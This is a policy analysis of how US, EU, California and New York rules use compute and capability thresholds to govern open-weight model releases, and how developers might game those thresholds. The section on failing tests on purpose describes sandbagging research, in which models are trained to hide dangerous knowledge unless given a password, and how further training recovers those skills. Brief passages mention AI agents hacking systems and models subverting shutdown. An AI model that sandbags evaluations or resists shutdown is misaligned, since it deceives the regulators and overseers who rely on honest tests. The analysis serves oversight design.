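In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed the first American controls on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for some companies and destinations. The rule put these weights in a new category of controlled goods, ECCN 4E091, which Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes as closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models needed no licence. The agency said this was its general practice and cited NTIA's report.

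The rule also compared closed models with open ones. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The threshold was therefore whichever of two numbers was larger:

threshold = max(10^26, operations used to train the most advanced published model)

When the rule appeared, the effective threshold was 10^26 operations, because no open-weight model had been trained with that much compute. If a developer had then published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. This is a reasonable use of marginal risk, since a thief gains little from stealing a closed model if a better one is free to download.

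Using compute made the comparison less accurate. An efficient open model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would not have moved the threshold no matter how capable it was. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* instead describes the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open ones. That version would follow risk more closely, but a company would have to test both models to apply it.

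Because the rule exempted published weights, a company could post the weights of a model above the threshold where anyone in China could download them, but needed a licence to send them to China directly. One of the rule's stated benefits was time to understand each generation of models before the most advanced weights spread around the world, but publishing the weights would have ended that time immediately.

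The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

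The Commerce Department seems to have formally repealed the January 2025 rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new rule, in force since 19 November, that restored earlier licence requirements for chips. An investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports the repeal itself. Both focus on chips, but repealing the whole rule would remove 4E091 too. The repeal changes nothing for open weights, because the rule never restricted them.

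### The EU AI Act

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under one, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) relates this threshold to a model with one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size would reach 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

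Developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source models from the documentation requirement only. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely.

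Many open-weight models may not qualify for the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that a developer loses it by charging for commercial use, or by collecting personal data, other than for security, in return for access. Meta's Llama models would probably not qualify either, because their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

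The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. Such a model loses the open-source exemption. Under Article 55, its developer must also evaluate the model (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

These duties don't forbid publication, but some are very hard for a developer to carry out afterwards, such as reporting incidents that involve copies on other people's machines. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although that can't undo an open release.

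The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's explanatory text says early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because compliance is harder after the weights are released. A developer that has notified the Commission and carried out its duties can publish without a waiting period or approval.

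A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The most promising argument comes from the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B is well above 10^25 FLOP, but by late 2026 it was far behind the leading models, so Meta would have a good case. The definition prevents some needless restrictions on old models, but it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's L3 tier, because the standard rises with every stronger hosted model.

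The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
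- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Apart from the 10,000 business users, the annex gives no values or weights for these criteria. That lets the Commission designate an efficient or specialised model below the compute threshold, but a developer can't tell in advance whether its model will be designated. For an open release, the Commission would also have to act before publication, when it may not know the model exists.

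People who modify a published model face a separate threshold of one third of the original training compute. *EU Commission* (Orrick, 2025) notes that this is only an "indicative criterion" and that the new duties cover only the modification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says the underlying test is whether the model's generality, capability or systemic risk has changed significantly, which regulators judge case by case.

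Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took roughly 25 per cent as much compute as training V3, which is below the one-third criterion. An outside company that had downloaded V3 and done the same work would have produced one of the best reasoning models of early 2025 without meeting the criterion. Orrick says that an original developer's later changes belong to the same model, so DeepSeek itself couldn't have avoided the criterion this way. The Commission could still have found that the outside company had changed the model significantly, but the company would have had a reasonable argument that it had no obligations.

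### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047 came closest to using a compute threshold in a ban on release. The final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A developer could not make such a model publicly available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyber attacks on critical infrastructure.

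At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. The cost condition would therefore have set the threshold in practice, at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and that threshold would have risen as computing got cheaper.

The bill's treatment of modified copies worried developers of open-weight models. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, or for $10 million or less, the result counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't cause critical harm. Almost all modifications of open weights fall below those limits, including the removal of safeguards. The bill did drop one impossible demand by requiring the developer to be able to shut down only the copies of its model that it controlled.

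This assigned responsibility sensibly in one respect, because only the original developer can test the model before release. But "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable care" aren't measurable. A cautious developer that couldn't predict how a court would interpret those terms might have withheld a harmless model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the trigger, but a lower threshold would have addressed it.

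Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the bar. It has been in force since January 2026. The threshold covers compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who deploys a model above the threshold must publish a short report on it, and "deploy" includes letting other people copy or modify the model, so the duty applies to open releases.

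Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The state therefore sets the compute threshold, and each company chooses its own danger threshold. A developer whose framework forbids publishing a model above a certain level of danger could be penalized for publishing one anyway, while a competitor with a looser framework would be free to publish a similar model.

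The law also limits how developers can use marginal risk. They can disregard the risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can't dismiss a danger by pointing to an open model that gives the same answers, so small increases in risk can't accumulate as they can under a purely relative threshold.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change in a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments removed this prohibition and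 brought the Act close to California's law, with duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

The distillation clause was a good idea, but its threshold was too high. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 would have taken about 1,700 H100-hours, or roughly $3,500 at $2 an hour.

### Federal proposals

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which uses a test of dangerous capability as its trigger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order directed agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine them before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified benchmark is harder to train for, but a developer can't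 tell how close its model is to the threshold.

The US government's AI risk review seems to leave out open-weight models. The White House decided not to publish the review framework, but Tech Brew reported in August that the framework covered only closed, state-of-the-art models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the exclusion short-sighted. For example, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from review, even though version 1.1, a hosted model, got into an outside company's systems during a cyber-security test.

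Defenders of the exclusion argue that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. But this review tests cyber ability, which remains when the safeguards are gone. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply, that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. That is true, but it is harder to do with a hosted model, and the provider may notice. An open-weight model needs the 30 days more than a hosted one does, because its developer can't fix anything after release.

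MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail, with enforcement through hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. The technology reporter Tony Peng objects that copies spread worldwide within minutes of publication, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding users. A ban's effect would depend on the model's size. Most people would have to rent servers to run a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a cloud company could refuse them, but a ban would hardly affect a model that fits on a gaming computer. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

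Two bills in Congress would bar some releases. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that nobody could deploy such a model unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme, and that "deploy" explicitly includes an open-source release. The developer would have to hand over the weights, code and training data on request, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. A developer that completed the programme could still publish the model, even if the test results were alarming.

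The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, has no compute threshold. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. The bill would also ban less capable systems with certain precursor traits, including, according to Common Dreams, the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

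The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy these systems, so it would also bar publishing their weights. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls "the corporate death penalty".

The definitions are the bill's main weakness as a threshold. "A broad range of domains or tasks" could describe something that doesn't exist yet, or models that people already use, since GLM-5.2 does about as well as the leading closed models on PhD-level science questions. The summary includes no test for deciding which models qualify. Subverting shutdown is easier to test for, but the result can depend on the set-up, as it did in Concordia AI's shutdown tests of a DeepSeek model. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence,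 but it could not do this once people had downloaded the weights.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes them first.

Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, companies that accepted an antitrust exemption would have to release some models openly once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute wants a predictable schedule because American open releases are now voluntary and one-off, so other developers can't plan around them.

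This is the only proposal here that treats needless restriction as the main problem. Its effect would depend almost entirely on what the evaluators counted as a pass. If they tested only the published version, the schedule could force the release of a model that an attacker could make dangerous with a little fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues also want decisions about openness to be based on demonstrated safety, but they propose tiers of access, which leave options between publishing a model and withholding it.

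### Bars, duties and exemptions

The table groups the rules by what they do, or would do, to a developer who wants to publish weights.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect on an open-weight release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bars release** | | | |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a costly distillation | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Amended before taking effect |
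| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Barred unless the developer joins federal testing | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Described abilities and precursor traits | Barred | Not law |
| **Adds duties** | | | |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological sequence data | Reports to the government | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
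| EU AI Act, other general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | Copyright policy and data summary; documentation too if the licence doesn't qualify | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published report; safety framework for large companies | In force |
| RAISE Act as amended | Close to SB 53 | Safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
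| **Leaves published weights alone** | | | |
| Export rule, ECCN 4E091 | 10^26 operations, or the most advanced published model if higher | None | Never enforced; reportedly repealed |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Apparently none | Voluntary review under way |
| **Requires release** | | | |
| Manhattan Institute plan | Passing an independent risk evaluation | Compulsory for companies that take the antitrust exemption | Proposal |

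DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two top-scoring open-weight models of June 2026, would have fallen below nearly all of these compute thresholds. It used about a tenth of the compute that would trigger the American rules. In the EU, its developer would have to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, provided that the model's licence qualified and that post-training didn't push its total compute above 10^25 FLOP.

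## How thresholds are gamed and which designs resist it

By the 6ND formula, DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with 3 per cent less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. No public evidence settles whether this was a coincidence or DeepSeek stopped there to avoid the threshold.

Gaming a threshold means changing how one trains, counts or tests a model to stay under it, without making the model correspondingly less dangerous. Thresholds can also drift out of date, as training methods improve and capable models come in under a number that nobody was trying to avoid. A regulator can correct for drift by lowering the threshold, but a developer who is gaming the rule can aim for the new number. Cohere has warned that compute thresholds create an incentive for gaming, and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, makes a similar argument.

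Much of what looks like evasion is probably ordinary change in how developers train models. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since turned to distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training, and would have done so without any threshold. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, and small models are faster and cheaper to run.

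Lawmakers can also set a threshold in the wrong place from the start. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

### The cheapest way under each threshold

| Measure | Cheapest evasion | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Delete seldom-used experts, or publish part of the model as a separate download | Usually a little ability |
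| Training compute | Stop slightly short, or record some of the work as something other than training | Almost nothing |
| General benchmarks | Test at low effort or without tools | Good publicity |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Make little effort to draw out the skill, or train the model to fail | Almost nothing, if nobody else tests the model |
| Comparison with existing models | Choose a flattering reference model | Nothing |

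A developer loses little capability by stopping at the threshold if the planned run would only just exceed it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it takes 14.4 per cent more compute to produce an improvement they can confidently detect. A developer planning a run of 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore stop at 10^25 without a measurable loss of capability. One planning 5 × 10^25 would have to give up much more.

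A developer could avoid a compute threshold by splitting a large training run into stages. California's vetoed SB 1047 seems to have allowed this, because it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as letting a developer train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 5 × 10^25, and remain outside its scope. SB 53 closed this gap by also counting the compute used for later modifications, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

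Splitting a run between companies is harder to prevent. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and three others each add 2.9 × 10^24 in turn. Each addition is below the EU's one-third criterion for modified models, but the final model has been trained with a total of 1.77 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still step in. Casper and colleagues would clarify the rules by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, although companies that cooperate without a contract might not be covered. The problem seems to have been hypothetical when the Commission drafted its criterion. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported that the AI Office knew of no modification large enough to make someone the provider of a systemic-risk model.

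Reclassifying work is easier than splitting it. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, and the rescinded American order didn't count such work. Epoch also finds that existing rules leave out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer near a limit could shift effort into either. Similarly, Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million for training V3 excludes the cost of R1, from which V3 learned. DeepSeek had no cost threshold to avoid, but another company could use the same accounting to get under one.

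A developer could also train a series of models, each learning from the last. In a technique called kickstarting, the student can surpass its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos note that neither the American order nor the AI Act made clear whether to count this kind of reuse when the teacher is below the threshold.

A developer has to publish a smaller file to get under a parameter threshold, but it could offer the removed lookup tables or extra experts as an optional download, and users would then add them back.

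Developers can also game rules that compare a new model with existing ones by releasing it in stages. Suppose the highest-scoring open model gets 60 on a danger test, the rule allows an increase of five points, and a developer has a model that scores 68. The developer can publish a weaker version that scores 64 and then the full model, which is only four points higher. Raman and colleagues recommend measuring increases in risk against "appropriate base cases". To prevent staged releases from getting around the rule, those base cases would have to exclude the developer's own recent releases.

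### Failing a test on purpose

Developers normally want high scores, and most worries about benchmarks concern inflated results. A rule that restricts high-scoring models gives developers a reason to score low. On general benchmarks the two incentives partly offset each other, because a developer that advertises a score of 70 per cent can't credibly report 55 to a regulator. Regulators have fewer advertised scores to compare against in biology, since few customers choose a model for its knowledge of viruses.

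A developer can get a low score on a danger test without lying, by allowing the model few attempts or leaving its refusals in place. It could also train the model to answer badly. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. The models also did badly on test questions that were not used in training, so keeping the official questions secret would not have revealed the hidden knowledge.

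Further training is a better defence against hidden skills. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in 2024 that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring back skills that a model had been taught to show only when given a password. A malicious fine-tuning test should therefore reveal many skills that a developer has hidden, provided someone else runs it.

A simpler method would be to submit one version for testing and publish another. Meta did something similar in April 2025 to get a higher score, reaching second place on LMArena, a popular ranking, with a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation while publishing the weights of a different version. A developer trying to avoid a restriction could submit a weaker model than the one it publishes. To prevent this, a regulator could record a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, a short code that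 changes if any number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the published file. This would cost a small developer almost nothing. Compressed copies would have different hashes, so the developer would also have to show how it made them.

There seems to be no public case of an AI developer deliberately lowering a score to escape a safety rule.

### Whether developers cluster below the lines

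If developers often stopped short of 10^25 FLOP, a chart of models by training compute would show a cluster just below that value and a gap just above it. No published study appears to have looked for or found such a cluster.

That is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the available estimates are too rough to show a cluster. An estimate off by a factor of two could place a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP anywhere from 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25. Developers also had little reason to game the rules until recently. The Commission could not fine them under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, and the American threshold of 10^26 was well above the training compute of open models at the time.

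Some advisers discuss how to stay under a threshold. A guide on the website humanxai (2026) recommends that companies planning to fine-tune a model "set a hard limit below the regulatory threshold". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes distillation as a possible way to avoid the EU's threshold. Neither document is evidence that a developer has used these methods.

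Clustering just below thresholds is well documented in other regulated fields. French companies took on extra duties, including setting up a works council, when they reached 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that far more firms had 49 employees than 50. Researchers at the French statistics office had earlier found that this bulge was much smaller in payroll records than in tax data, so some firms were probably adjusting the headcount they reported rather than the number of people they employed.

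In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found in 2013 that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. If AI developers respond the same way, they will game compute accounts and test reports before they change how they train their models.

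### Combining two measures

Suppose 1,000 models await release and 100 of them are dangerous. A regulator has two measures with independent errors, each of which misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones.

If a flag from either measure is enough to restrict a model, then

dangerous models missed = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

harmless models restricted = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%

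If the rule requires both flags,

dangerous models missed = 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

harmless models restricted = 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

Under a rule that applies danger tests only to models above a compute threshold, a developer faces a restriction only if its model exceeds the threshold and then does badly in the tests. Even perfect tests would miss the 20 per cent of dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

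The table compares four designs that use the same danger test. The third sets a compute threshold low enough to miss only 2 per cent of dangerous models, but it also sends half of the harmless ones for testing. The fourth tests any model that exceeds a compute threshold or a set score on a general benchmark.

| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models missed (of 100) | Harmless models restricted (of 900) |
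|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | 20 | 90 |
| Compute filter, then test | 170 | 36 | 9 |
| Much lower compute filter, then test | 548 | 22 | 45 |
| Compute or benchmark filter, then test | 267 | 23 | 17 |

The last design misses only slightly more of the dangerous models than testing everything does, and it needs about a quarter of the tests. This largely answers Transformer's objection that testing every model would be a "death knell for many startups". Developers would still have to run the general benchmark on every model, but most already do.

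These results depend on the errors being independent. For two measures that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16r

where r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0 it is 4 per cent, and with r = 0.75 it is 16 per cent, hardly better than one measure alone. Distillation makes the errors of compute and size coincide in this way, because a student model is small and also cheap to train. The 8-billion-parameter student of R1 would fall below a threshold of 100 billion parameters and below one of 10^24 FLOP. A general benchmark can catch such a student, so it is a better partner for compute than parameter count is.

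A rule that applies only when a model exceeds two thresholds is easier to evade than one that applies when it exceeds either, because the developer has to stay under only one of them, whichever is easier. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on computing performance and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept the performance of its A100, cut the data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result as the A800. A year later the government dropped the data-rate condition. By then Chinese companies had bought many such chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a similarly modified H100.

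SB 1047 had the same weakness, since it covered a model only if the model exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. Casper and colleagues explain that a developer could trade compute for cost, because machine-generated training data is cheap but takes a lot of compute to produce, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. Casper and colleagues would cover a model that exceeds either threshold.

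### Rules that look past the number

A rebuttable presumption like the EU's reduces needless restrictions but does nothing about dangerous models below the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported such a mechanism alongside a revised threshold. Rebutting the presumption takes lawyers and technical evidence, so it helps companies most if they can afford both.

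The Commission can use designation to cover models that the presumption based on a compute threshold misses. Pinsent Masons says the Commission has broad scope to designate models with equivalent impact or capabilities. A developer gains little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the Commission can designate its model anyway. To learn of open releases in time to designate them, the Commission would need advance notice, for example 30 days for any model above a tenth of the threshold. A small developer would have to file a form, wait a month and accept some uncertainty about whether the regulator will intervene.

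An anti-avoidance clause targets deliberate attempts to get around a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and deliberately splitting a larger sum to avoid the report is a crime. A similar clause for AI could count training runs, models and companies together if they form part of one plan. It would work well against split runs and spin-off companies, which leave evidence such as contracts and shared files. It would work badly against developers who stop training just below the threshold, because a run that ends at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for good technical reasons looks the same as one that ends there to avoid the law. Honest developers near the threshold would therefore need to keep records of why they stopped, while those far below it would not.

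Companies cluster below a threshold when crossing it brings many obligations at once, so regulators can also weaken the incentive to evade by adding duties gradually. California does this to some extent by reserving its full duties for companies with high revenue, as a California State Assembly committee analysis explains.

### Counting the company

A threshold on a company's total spending makes most accounting tricks pointless, such as splitting a run, hiding a teacher model or relabelling synthetic data, because all of the company's computing counts towards one total. Epoch AI suggests regulating organisations partly because doing so avoids arguments over which computing belongs to which model.

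SB 53, the law in force, uses revenue, which is a poorer measure for this purpose. Legislators added the revenue threshold to protect small companies, setting it first at $100 million in a California State Assembly draft and later at $500 million. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't get under the threshold by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary. But the threshold can miss a developer that earns very little from its models because it gives them away, or a well-funded start-up with no revenue, while a threshold based on computing spending would cover both.

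It would also be harder to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours and purpose. They designed the system to verify an industry-wide slowdown, and concede that the basic version could not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat. They argue that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That is much smaller than the typical gap between two estimates of one model's compute.

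A company threshold would exempt most small developers. This would benefit them, but it is also the threshold's main defect for open releases, because a small company could fine-tune or distil a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars. A company threshold can therefore only supplement a test of the model.

### Tests outside the developer's control

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training a model on the answers or training it to fail those particular questions. But van der Weij and colleagues showed that a developer can still train a model to hide its knowledge of a whole subject. Secret questions cost small developers little money, but without a public practice set, a developer may spend months on a model it won't be allowed to publish.

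Outside testers prevent more kinds of gaming because they choose the effort setting, the number of attempts and the reference models. How well this works depends heavily on who pays them. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat in which some plants had randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose measurements could be repeated as a check. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. A similar fund for AI testing could charge large developers more, so that small laboratories wouldn't have to pay the full cost of a biology or cyber evaluation.

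California relies mainly on the developers, although GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that SB 53 lets government bodies verify developers' claims.

### Margins and revisions

The safety margins that Raman and colleagues recommend help with measurement error and drift, but they deter gaming only if they are large. If a regulator lowers a threshold from 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, developers can stay under it by stopping training slightly earlier, but staying under 10^24 would require them to give up a lot of capability.

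Small developers bear much of the burden of a large margin. The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made this argument against a bill that Anthropic drafted. He predicted that its threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (October 2026 post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times more.

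How serious this is depends on what the threshold triggers. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^24 about $700,000. If danger tests cost $200,000, they would add 3 per cent to the cost of the larger run and 29 per cent to the cost of the smaller one. Sacks's objection to testing is therefore fairly weak at 10^25 and much stronger at 10^24, unless someone else pays for the tests.

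*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests pairing a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a lower one of about 10^24 FLOP for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would catch reasoning models trained with less compute, but most leading open models now have such post-training, so in practice the lower threshold would apply to nearly all of them.

Scheduled revision is the main remedy for drift, and the EU's experience suggests that a schedule works better than discretion. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on updating its threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it still had not committed to a change by April 2026. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from January 2027, considering whether outsiders can verify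 them and whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered. However, it can only recommend changes for the legislature to act on. Casper and colleagues propose revising thresholds every three to six months.

Fixing future values in advance would be faster but would rely on poor forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a range of 103 to 306 for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028. Frequent changes are also hard on small developers, because a threshold may move while their model is in training. A regulator could apply the threshold in force when training began, but that would exempt open-weight models it already had reason to test.

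Revising a threshold also gives companies and governments a chance to lobby. France and Germany pushed for a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi. Pinsent Masons observed that raising it would fit the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital rules, while lowering it would recognise what DeepSeek had achieved with less compute. A law could limit this pressure by stating what the threshold is meant to track.
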